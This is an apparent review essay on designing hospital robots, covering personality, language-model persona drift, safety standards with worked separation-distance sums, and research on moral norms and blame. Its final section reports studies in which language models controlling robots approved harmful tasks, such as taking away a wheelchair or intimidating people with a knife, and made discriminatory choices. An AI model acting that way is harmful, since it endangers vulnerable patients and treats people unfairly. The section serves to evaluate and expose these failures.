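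Esterwood and colleagues conclude that matching matters for people aged 45 to 64 but not for younger adults. This seems premature, because the result for the older group comes from two studies, and the estimate for the younger group is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as in the older group.

Later studies disagree on whether people prefer robots with traits like their own. *Human-Robot Trait Matching Effect* (Chai, Le and Li, 2025) reports three experiments in which consumers preferred robots whose warmth or competence matched their own. But *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a virtual character delivered a mental health programme. Matching how extraverted the character sounded to the user's own extraversion did not make people like it more or make the programme more effective.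 *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) suggests that people prefer a similar agent for emotional support, but often an authoritative or knowledgeable one for help with a decision.

Even if similarity does help, a hospital robot could hardly use it, because the robot meets dozens of people in a shift and would have to find out what each of them is like. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, had Ameca, a humanoid robot with an expressive face, interview each user for about four and a half minutes and build its own personality from the answers. The 25 participants trusted this robot more than one with a generic personality, and found it more consistent. The interview may be worth the time for a robot that will coach one patient for months, but it is too long for a nurse waiting for a lunch tray.

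### Personalities from language models

People notice the personalities that language models produce, at least when the contrast is strong. Hasan and colleagues showed people videos of two Nao robots, with opposite extremes of one trait, talking with a person. A different group of 15 people judged each trait. Fourteen correctly identified the more extraverted robot, and 14 identified the more open one. Thirteen were correct for agreeableness and for neuroticism, but only ten for conscientiousness, where guessing would have given about five. The researchers had also chosen topics to bring out each trait, such as losing a pet for neuroticism. Personality would be harder to recognise in a robot that has a moderate level of a trait and talks only about a neutral topic such as linen.

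People can notice a robot's personality, and even like it, without working better with the robot. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, 63 people drew objects on a touchscreen for a humanoid robot to guess. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the agreeable robot's likeability at 3.8 and the disagreeable one's at 2.5. But they were no more motivated with the agreeable robot, which guessed 6.6 of their 12 drawings on average, compared with 6.4 for the disagreeable one.

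The researchers nevertheless suggest that agreeableness may improve performance, because people who found the robot more agreeable tended to score higher. It is at least as likely that scoring higher made people find the robot more agreeable. A separate image-recognition program guessed what the drawings showed, and people whose drawings it recognised had more reason to find the robot pleasant.

A robot also has to keep its personality throughout a long conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three language models to be either sarcastic or cold (helpful but impersonal) and gave them scripted conversations of 100 turns. Another model scored the replies on 7-point scales. The table shows how much each style differed from the model's usual manner, early and late in the conversations.

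| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Two of the models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three became warmer and more humanlike when they were supposed to stay cold. None of these models is recent, and newer ones may keep a style for longer. But because the models differ, a hospital would have to test the one it plans to use and retest it after an update.

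One proposed explanation for persona drift is that the instructions come at the start of the conversation and carry less weight as it grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

Asking a robot's language model about its personality is a poor test of how it behaves. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) through 18 turns of conversation. When models played people with strong symptoms, their questionnaire scores for themselves hardly changed between turns 6 and 18, but other models' ratings of the symptoms in their conversation fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. A hospital robot could similarly keep describing itself as reserved while becoming more talkative.

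The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models drifted from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about therapy or philosophy, and hardly at all in those about coding. This suggests a robot's manner will be fairly stable when it talks about trays and least stable when a frightened patient confides in it. Giving the robot its instructions again for each delivery should limit drift on its rounds, but wouldn't help in one long conversation.

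### What a personality predicts

The main argument for giving a robot a consistent personality is that it makes the robot easier to predict. If a hospital robot always speaks briefly and waits by the door, nurses learn where to look for it and don't wonder whether its silence means something is wrong.

However, a personality expressed through a robot's voice mostly predicts how the robot will speak. A nurse can tell from a robot's cheerful greeting that it will probably greet her cheerfully tomorrow, but not that it will bring the right medicines. The trait she most needs to know about is conscientiousness, which Hasan and colleagues' viewers found hardest to recognise. A robot can show conscientiousness by arriving on time for a year. Hasan and colleagues point out that people usually show it through what they do over a long time rather than how they talk.

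### Attachment

People can also become fond of a robot with a likeable personality. Mou's (2020) review of robot personality lists a 2007 experiment in which people played Mastermind with iCat, a robot with a cat's face. The robot's agreeableness affected how much they hesitated to switch it off. Such hesitation would be dangerous on a hospital ward, where a nurse may have to stop a robot at once.

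Companion robots are partly meant to inspire attachment. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes University of Glasgow research on which faces and voices give these robots the most emotional appeal, and notes that some older people say the robots ease their loneliness. The 24 volunteers in the research said it was very important to be able to read the robot's emotions, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred, which is a reason to doubt that an appealing personality is also a predictable one.

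The objection is therefore much stronger for a delivery robot, since people's affection does little to help it do its job. It also applies to a companion robot that the user cannot keep, as when a patient grows attached to a robot on the ward and loses it when she goes home.

### Stereotypes

Designers who choose whatever personality people accept most readily may copy stereotypes about who does which job. In *When stereotypes meet robots*, Tay, Jung and Park (2014) had 164 people meet a robot that acted as either a health-care worker or a security guard, with a male or female manner and an extraverted or introverted personality. Participants preferred robots that fitted the stereotype of the job. According to Grassini and Guidi's (2026) summary, participants preferred extraverted robots in health care and introverted ones in security. They also preferred female robots in health care and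 male robots in security.

Grassini and Guidi tested gendered looks and personalities again by showing 329 people a picture of a robot, in most cases with a description of its character. People thought a masculine-looking robot more suitable than a feminine-looking one for stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, but the robot's looks made no difference for tasks such as looking after a child or preparing meals. This weakens the case for making a care robot look female, though it does not overturn the earlier result, because participants judged only a picture.

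Even if people prefer robots that fit gender stereotypes, that is a poor reason to build them that way. If every robot that fetches and comforts has a woman's voice and every robot that gives orders has a man's, patients will see the stereotype acted out each day. Tay and colleagues found that matching a robot's personality to its job mattered more than matching its gender to its job, so designers can make a care robot warm without making it female. This does not remove the problem entirely, since many people think of warmth itself as feminine, so a hospital could also give its security robot a kind manner.

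### Personality in a working machine

Some people don't want a delivery robot to have a personality. About half of the people who used the robot receptionist described earlier treated it as an information kiosk, and they would probably find an extraverted delivery robot tiresome after a few deliveries. Other people may not find an outgoing robot entertaining either. Hasan and colleagues' viewers rated the videos about extraversion as only slightly more engaging than neutral, a difference that could be due to chance.

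But a designer can't leave personality out, because people infer one from movement alone, as they did with the silent robot arm. The practical choice for a hospital is a robot that speaks briefly and has a plain, even-tempered personality that nurses stop noticing after a week. A language model may drift from this personality, so the hospital should write the robot's routine announcements in advance and use the model only for questions the script doesn't cover.

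## Physical safety and feeling safe

"Safety" can mean three things here. Physical safety depends on how likely the robot is to hurt someone, and how badly. A loaded delivery robot can break a patient's foot however pleasant its personality. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot, and even one that never touches anyone can frighten people. Psychological safety, as the management researcher Amy Edmondson uses the term, is a belief shared by members of a group that they can admit a mistake or raise a worry without being punished or humiliated.

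*A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) lists "psychological safety" among several names that HRI researchers give to perceived safety. The term can also mean feeling able to speak up without being blamed, and the difference matters on a hospital ward. A nurse may feel quite safe beside a robot but keep quiet about a near miss, because her manager would see from the robot's log that she had left a chair in its way. The hospital then doesn't learn about a hazard that could injure the next person.

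### Manners that prevent injuries

People keep one another safe partly by following norms. A hospital porter pushing a bed calls out before he reverses, slows down at blind corners and gives a patient on crutches plenty of room. These habits let other people plan their own movements. Safety is therefore a social value, like politeness, even though much of it depends on brakes and sensors.

*Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* gives the example of a robot that rushes towards someone and turns away just before hitting them. Even without contact, the robot is likely to cause a good deal of stress, and it could cause an injury, since a frail patient who jumps back may fall. A 2024 review of robot navigation, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, likewise warns that if designers neglect perceived safety, physical safety may suffer.

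Researchers have nevertheless paid more attention to physical safety than to whether people feel safe. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

### How industrial standards limit injury

Factories used to protect workers by putting robots in cages. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a space with people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, list its four methods:

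- **Safety-rated monitored stop**: the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding**: a person steers the robot by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring**: the robot slows down or stops early enough that it is never moving when a person reaches it.
- **Power and force limiting**: the robot may touch a person, but too gently to exceed a limit for the part of the body it touches.

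For separation monitoring, a factory can use a laser scanner to detect people in two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. If the outer zone began 2 metres away and the inner one 1 metre away, the robot would move at half speed when the person was 1.5 metres away.

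Force limiting works by restricting speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the energy the robot transfers in a collision must stay below a threshold. Treating the body as a spring gives

½μv² ≤ F² / 2k

Here v is the robot's speed, F is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, and k is the stiffness of that part. μ is the product of the robot's and the person's moving masses divided by their sum. As an invented example, if F is 150 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's moving mass is 40 kg, a 10 kg robot could move at up to 0.34 m/s, but a 160 kg loaded trolley could move at only 0.17 m/s. A speed that is safe when a robot is empty may therefore be too fast when it is carrying a load.

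In 2025, ISO issued a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report, it incorporates the requirements of the separate 2016 specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) places the separation formulas in an annex that is binding on anyone who claims to meet the standard, and the method for measuring force and pressure in an annex that only gives guidance. The 2016 specification is still in circulation. ISO (2025) describes it as a complement to the new edition, and ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* includes both.

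### Calculating the separation distance

The separation distance is how far from a person the robot must begin to stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula in ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are:

- Sₕ, how far the person moves before the robot has stopped
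- Sᵣ, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake
- Sₛ, how far it moves while braking
- C, how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
- Z_d and Z_r, allowances for errors in locating the person and the robot

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a hospital robot that is approaching at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and travels 0.15 metres while braking. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres.

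- The person moves for the whole 0.4 seconds: 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot moves at full speed for 0.1 seconds: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- Braking adds 0.15 m and the allowances 0.20 m.

The total is 1.09 metres. More than half of it comes from the person's movement, so the robot's reaction time has a large effect. If slower software took 0.5 seconds to detect the person, the distance would rise to 2.13 metres.

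The robot's speed matters too. With the same reaction time, braking strength and allowances, the distances would be:

| Robot's speed | Person moves | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |

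The calculated distance is adequate only if the person moves no faster than assumed. According to Bricher and Müller, a system that cannot measure a person's speed has to assume 1.6 m/s when they are more than half a metre away, and 2.0 m/s when they are closer. If a child ran down the corridor at 3 m/s, the robot in the example would need to begin stopping when the child was 1.65 metres away. If it began at 1.09 metres, it could still be moving when the child reached it.

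### Standards for hospitals and walking robots

The new ISO 10218 does not apply to the hospital robot. Its scope, set out in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482 is probably the closest fit, as long as the robot does not count as a medical device. Its current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. A revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to commercial uses and had reached the final approval stage by June 2026.

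The revision may not give a hospital the numbers it needs. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, criticizes the revision for covering hazards and risk assessment without setting limits or proposing test methods for the complexities of people working with robots. If Lee is right, a hospital would know it had to assess the risk of a collision in a crowded corridor, but not what level of risk was acceptable.

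Walking robots are also harder to stop safely, because a robot on two legs may fall over when its power is cut, whereas a four-wheeled trolley can stand still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person. The study therefore calculates a separation distance from the longest stopping time measured, but does not present that distance as certified.

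ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), which was at the committee stage in June 2026. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not appear before mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

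Manufacturers can't wait for these texts, because a new European Union regulation on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a buyers' guide checked five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, including the two drafts, and found that ISO had not yet published any of them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to write those standards by 2028 and to cover ethics and social impact as well as safety.

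A separate working group, HRI4Humanoids, wants to standardise humanoids' social behaviour. Its paper *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* covers topics including distance, touch and gaze, which affect both whether people feel safe around a robot and whether they find it polite.

### Safe distances and polite distances

The anthropologist Edward Hall argued in the 1960s that people keep different distances for different kinds of contact. Intimate distance, for embracing or whispering, extends to about 0.45 metres. Personal distance, for friends, runs from there to about 1.2 metres, and social distance, for strangers and business, starts beyond that.

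The 1.09 metres in the example lies just inside personal distance. A robot could therefore meet the formula while keeping up its full speed until it was closer to a stranger than another stranger would normally come. If both keep approaching until the robot has stopped, they will not collide, but only the 0.2 metres of allowances will be left between them, which is whispering distance.

A designer can't substitute a polite distance for a safe one, or the reverse. At 0.5 m/s, a robot needs only 0.69 metres to stop in time, so it could follow a visitor at 0.8 metres all the way down the corridor, which would be rude but would satisfy the formula. A robot that moves at 2.0 m/s and stays 1.5 metres away keeps a proper social distance but is unsafe, because it needs 2.12 metres to stop in time.

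Hall's distances also describe people, and may not suit robots. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) note in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* that experiments on robots approaching people to start a conversation have produced conflicting results. In some, people wanted a robot to stay further away than a person would, and in others they let it come within intimate distance. Preferences also vary between countries.

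### What makes people feel safe

Neggers and colleagues measured how comfort changes with distance when a robot is only passing by. In their first experiment, 32 people walked along a corridor 2.2 metres wide while a Pepper robot drove past them at 0.35 m/s, and rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The average was 4.1 when the robot passed at 50 cm and 6.7 at 110 cm, measured between the centres of the robot and the person. Beyond 90 cm, each extra 10 cm made no reliable difference.

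The researchers suggest a passing distance of 80 cm, which would get a comfort rating of about 6, though they admit that the choice of 6 is arbitrary. This leaves a gap of about 36 cm between the robot and the person. With the reaction time, braking and allowances from the worked example, the formula would require a gap of 58 cm for a robot moving at 0.35 m/s. People can be comfortable with a smaller gap than the formula requires because they expect a robot driving straight past to keep going straight, whereas the formula allows for the possibility that the person might turn and walk into it. A robot that has to pass people in a narrow corridor would probably also need force limiting, so that bumping into someone did no harm.

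In the second experiment, an industrial robot 1.2 metres tall passed or overtook people at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 m/s. The analysis covered 21 people. Comfort generally fell as the robot's speed rose. It averaged 5.5 when the robot came towards people and 4.6 when it came from behind. Part of this gap arose because the robot overtook only at its two highest speeds, but people also preferred passing to overtaking at the same speed. Neggers and colleagues think this is because people cannot see where a robot behind them is going.

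At wider distances, people were more comfortable with the robot moving at 0.8 m/s than at 0.35 m/s. At the slower speed, they often had to wait for the robot to finish its run, which may have annoyed them, or they may have wondered why it was moving so slowly. Comfort ratings can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to danger. This is also a problem for measuring perceived safety, which Bartneck and colleagues define by both how dangerous people think a robot is and how comfortable they feel.

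Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, tested how safe people felt while keeping the protection against collisions nearly constant. Each of 48 people sorted small parts at a table while a light robot arm moved cubes beside them. The arm always kept enough distance to stop in time, but it moved in four ways. It followed either a fixed path or one it continually replanned around the person, and it did each with and without slowing down when the person's heart rate rose.

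| Way of moving | Average time to move a cube | Average safety rank (1 = felt safest) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | 20.0 s | 2.15 |
| Continually replanned path | 11.8 s | 2.77 |

People ranked the fixed path as safer, although the arm took much longer to do its work on that path. This suggests that they value predictability, but the arm also moved more slowly on the fixed path, so the experiment can't separate the effects of predictability and speed. Neither people's heart rates nor their ratings of how nervous or relaxed they felt differed reliably between the two paths.

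Slowing the arm in response to a person's heart rate did not help. On the fixed path, it lowered perceived safety from 4.3 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was barely statistically significant, but the researchers had expected an increase. They suggest that the arm stopped more often, which made people more anxious. This is a reason for the hospital robot to slow down smoothly and early instead of pausing each time a patient looks worried.

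Later work also points to predictability. Akalin and colleagues include it among six factors in perceived safety, along with comfort, trust, familiarity with robots, a sense of control and the context of use. In *Robots in the City* (2026), 15 of 25 respondents explained how they had judged the safety of streets with robots. One worried about collisions because it was hard to tell where a delivery robot or a humanoid would move, and felt especially uneasy about the humanoid because its purpose was unclear. Another had seen a video of a humanoid thrashing after a fall. These are only a few people's reasons, but the worry about thrashing is also a reasonable one about injury, since a trolley that loses power does not thrash.

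People also consider what will happen if a robot fails at its job. In an earlier video study by Akalin's group, viewers commented that they would feel safer with a care robot that looked for a lost object than with one that reminded them to take an important medicine. The robot may be equally likely to bump into someone during either task, but forgetting a medicine can do more harm than losing a pair of glasses.

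### Feeling safer near the same machine

Friendly behaviour can make people feel safer without making the robot any safer. Akalin and colleagues cite an experiment by Suvei and colleagues in which people felt safer with an approaching human-sized robot when it used social gaze. If the hospital robot turns its head towards people only when its scanner has detected them, its gaze is useful evidence that it will stop. But if it looks around on a timer, its gaze may reassure a patient it has not detected.

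Familiarity can have the same effect. In Tusseyeva and colleagues' experiment, average perceived safety rose from 3.9 in the first four-minute session to 4.3 in the second, whichever way the arm moved. The change was reasonable, because the arm was safe throughout and people had learned this. But nurses might get used to a robot with worn brakes just as quickly, as long as it didn't have to stop suddenly.

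Feeling safer can increase the risk of injury because people change what they do. Akalin and colleagues cite research by Takayama and colleagues in which people with experience of robots kept closer to them. If a nurse walks out 0.7 metres in front of the robot in the worked example because it has always stopped before, she leaves it 0.39 metres less than the formula requires. She is trusting the robot too much, as people did when they followed a lost robot through smoke. Underestimating a robot's safety can also cause problems. A visitor with a bad knee might take the stairs to avoid sharing a lift with a robot that could not hurt him.

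Perceived safety is a good design target only when it matches the risk. Some behaviour improves both actual and perceived safety. A robot that slows down early, keeps to a regular path and sounds a chime before a blind corner gives people more time to get out of its way and less reason to be afraid. A cheerful voice or a round face may only make people feel safer, so a hospital should test the robot's brakes with a full load before adding either. Sometimes the robot should make people feel less safe. If it is carrying boiling soup, for example, it should warn people to stand back instead of wishing them good morning.

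## Moral norms for robots

A robot that brakes in time and warns people about hot soup can still do wrong, for instance by giving a patient's medicine to someone else. Moral norms are the social norms that protect people from wrongs such as harm, theft, lies and unfair treatment. Someone who breaks a norm of politeness annoys others, but someone who breaks a moral norm wrongs them and earns blame. People who discuss "robot ethics" may have any of these questions in mind:

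- How should people use and treat robots? For example, may a hospital replace its night porters with them, and is it wrong to kick one?
- Which moral norms should a robot's behaviour meet?
- Can a robot be a moral agent, answerable for what it does?

A designer can decide how a robot should behave without settling whether it is a moral agent, just as an owner can teach a dog not to bite without deciding whether dogs are morally responsible.

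Research on how people should treat robots, such as how patients should treat a hospital's robot, is also of little help in deciding how robots should behave. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that cruelty to a robot is a real vice but kindness to one is not a real virtue. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people in the United States to judge characters who treated robots well or badly, and did not find this asymmetry. The test was rather weak, because participants' answers to the three questions about permissibility hardly agreed with one another.

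### Moral competence

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argue that any robot that helps or looks after people needs moral competence. They divide it into four parts: norms and a vocabulary for them, moral judgement, moral action and moral communication.

Suppose the hospital robot has an arm. A visitor stops it beside Mr Hill's bed, points to the tablets on his locker and says, "Could you take those and bring them out to me in the corridor?"

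The robot first needs the relevant norms, such as that only ward staff may move a patient's medicine and that the robot should help visitors who ask. It also needs concepts such as "allowed", "steal" and "on purpose". Without them, it can represent the request only as picking up an object and carrying it eight metres.

Moral judgement means recognising that the request would break a norm, and working out how serious this is and why the person is asking. The visitor may want to steal painkillers, or she may be Mr Hill's daughter, who has noticed that someone left him a double dose. People judge one another by what they knew, what they intended and what they could have prevented. A robot would need at least a rough version of this ability to tell the two cases apart.

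Moral action means choosing what to do when norms conflict, and then doing it. If the robot refuses, it would stop the visitor if they are a thief, but would otherwise leave a double dose within Mr Hill's reach. Calling a nurse and waiting by the locker would be right in both cases, so the robot can act well without finding out who the visitor is.

Moral communication covers refusing, explaining the refusal and responding to objections. The robot might tell the visitor that only staff may move medicines and that a nurse is coming. The robot must also accept correction, for example if the nurse explains that the pharmacist wants the tablets back.

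Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* adds that a robot that understood norms and could infer people's mental states would interact better with people. On the ward, such a robot might predict that a visitor it has refused will pick up the tablets herself.

A hospital can get much of this more cheaply by keeping medicines in a drawer that opens only with a staff card. The robot then needs no moral competence to refuse visitors. But the lock fails in cases its designer did not foresee. Suppose Mr Hill has an asthma attack in the corridor, his inhaler is in the drawer and his wife begs the robot to open it. The rule against giving medicines to visitors exists to protect patients, but here it would harm one. How much moral competence a robot needs depends largely on how often it will meet such cases and how quickly a nurse can reach it.

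### Different norms for robots and humans

Designers who copy human moral norms assume that people want a robot to do what a person in its place should do. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption in two online experiments with 316 people. In the story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees a train with no brakes carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more if it did not.

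Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared people in Japan and the United States. They distinguished norm judgements, about what someone may or should do, from blame judgements, which people make afterwards and base partly on the person's reasons and intentions. In the first experiment, they analysed answers from 503 people in Japan who read a translation of the mine story. In the second, 712 students in Japan and 422 online workers in the United States read a harder version, in which the only way to stop the train was to open a chute that would drop a miner to his death.

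The table shows how many participants thought it permissible to sacrifice the one miner. The first row comes from the researchers' reanalysis of data from 127 people in the 2015 study.

| Story and country | Permissible for a robot | Permissible for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, United States | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Switch, Japan | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| Chute, United States | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Chute, Japan | 50.6% | 39.7% |

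The Japanese participants were more permissive toward the robot than toward the human in both stories. Among the Americans, the eight-point gap in the first story could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), and it disappeared in the second.

The results for blame were more alike across the two countries. In the chute story, participants rated blame from 0 to 100. If the agent let the four miners die, they gave the robot 23.7 and the human 14.3. If it opened the chute, they gave the robot 42.4 and the human 41.2. The pattern did not differ reliably between the countries, although the extra blame for the robot's inaction was not significant among the Americans alone.

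These figures leave out people who refused to judge a robot morally, for instance because it was "just a robot" or because they blamed its designers. In the chute experiment, 25 per cent of the Americans and 19 per cent of the Japanese who read about a robot refused.

Later work mostly supports the difference in blame but not the difference in norms. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) describes thirteen 2025 studies by Malle and colleagues in which people held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed humans less for doing nothing. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), however, found no difference in blame. In its stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whoever broke the norm, human or machine.

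How much people blame an agent for acting also varies. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three studies in which people blamed a robot more for inaction than for action. In the chute story, however, they blamed it more for action.

One explanation for the difference in blame is that people can easily imagine how hard the choice was for a human. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), a study of decisions about a lethal military strike, suggests another explanation, that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure that could justify its actions. If so, people may excuse a nurse who refuses a visitor on the ward sister's orders more readily than a robot with the same orders.

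### The norms for programmers

Chen and Xie's experiment suggests that what a human or a robot should do may be the wrong question for designers to ask. In August 2025, they gave 1,002 US adults the mine story with the switch. Some participants judged a repairman and some judged a robot. Others read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and judged either the robot or the engineers.

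| Who participants judged | Permissible to switch the train | Should switch the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People held the repairman and the robot to much the same norms, but were less willing to sacrifice the miner when the story mentioned the engineers. The contrast was clearest between the two robots. The difference between the engineers and the repairman was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050 for "permissible" and 0.058 for "should").

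Chen and Xie explain this by suggesting that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to leaving such a decision to a machine. Either explanation could apply in a hospital. A nurse who once hands an inhaler to a patient's wife without checking who she is makes a single judgement under pressure, but a hospital that programs forty robots to do the same sets a policy with plenty of time to think about it, so people may reasonably hold it to a stricter standard. The hospital can therefore sensibly base the robot's norms on what a good porter would do at first, but it also has to ask whether programming a robot to do the same is acceptable.

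Decisions about medicine are more relevant to delivery robots than choices about who dies, which few of them will ever face. People seem to judge these medical decisions differently depending on what the robot does. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and results are identical. Yet they accept both human and robot nurses disobeying an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found a broader aversion across nine studies of medical, legal, military and driving decisions, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. The later result on disobedience suggests that this aversion has limits. A robot that declines to deliver Mr Hill's tablets and calls a nurse will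 probably be more acceptable than one that forces him to swallow them.

### Robots that weaken human norms

A robot can also affect what the people around it think is right. In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams identified one way this can happen by accident. When a request is ambiguous, a robot's dialogue software may ask for clarification before any other part of the system has checked whether the request is acceptable.

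Suppose there are two bottles on Mr Hill's locker, and the visitor tells the robot, "Take his tablets." The robot asks, "Do you mean the white ones or the blue ones?" This question makes sense only if the robot is willing to take one of the bottles, but its moral check may still stop it from taking either after she answers.

In Jackson and Williams's experiment, clarifying questions of this kind misled people about what the robot was willing to do and weakened their sense that the act was wrong in that situation. The experiment does not show that the effect lasts or spreads to other situations. The risk is greatest for people who are unsure, since a visitor who already thinks it is fine to take a relative's tablets would not need a robot's encouragement.

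The remedy is for the robot to list the possible meanings of the request and check each one against its norms before it replies. If every meaning is forbidden, it refuses. If only some are, it asks about the acceptable ones or explains the difference. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022), Jackson and Williams built this into a robot's software and found in an experiment that it reduced both problems.

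The problem is questions that take the request for granted, such as "The white ones or the blue ones?" In the wallet experiment, the robot's question challenged the request, and viewers thought the search no less wrong than they did after a rebuke.

If a robot can weaken a norm by accident, its maker could also use it to strengthen norms that the ward's staff never agreed to. Some participants in Mott and colleagues' 2026 experiment worried about this. A hospital should therefore let staff see and dispute the list of things its robot objects to.

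### Harmful instructions and discrimination

Language models allow a robot to respond to requests that no programmer anticipated, including harmful ones. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether several models would reject harmful requests. They told each model that it controlled a robot with arms and could talk to people directly or by phone, then asked whether each task on a list was acceptable and how feasible it was. Thirty-one of the tasks were harmful, such as blackmail, theft and taking away someone's mobility aid. They tested only the models' answers, so no physical robot attempted the tasks.

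King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model tested failed, and that the models overwhelmingly approved an instruction to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife or to photograph people in the shower without their consent.

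The word "feasible" makes some of these failures hard to interpret. Rating theft as feasible but unacceptable is correct, but the study counts any feasible rating for a harmful task as a failure. Approving the removal of a crutch is more worrying. The request may have passed because it sounds like tidying up, and a hospital robot will get many innocent requests to move crutches.

The study also treats a model as unsafe if it makes even one such mistake. This is a sensible standard for a robot that will receive thousands of requests, but it does not distinguish bad models from much better ones. A model that wrongly accepted 5 per cent of harmful tasks would have about an 80 per cent chance of accepting at least one of the 31, if its mistakes were independent. A model that accepted half of harmful tasks would almost certainly accept at least one, so both would probably be rated unsafe.

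Discrimination is harder to prevent because it can occur even when the instruction is harmless. Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to make everyday decisions about people described only by a characteristic such as nationality or disability. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose a person without a disability to cook dinner, even when the other person's disability had no bearing on cooking. When choosing which hotel guest to help with luggage, it preferred a white guest to one described as "Gypsy", but preferred one described as "Romani" to the white guest.

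Mistral 7B instead gave most tasks to people from less powerful groups. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the results show why a robot that refuses harmful requests could still treat patients unfairly. If a nurse asks it to find someone to help move a chair, the request is harmless and the robot has no reason to refuse. The hospital would do better to keep patients' religion, nationality and disabilities out of decisions that do not require them, and to test the robot with pairs of requests that differ only in those details.

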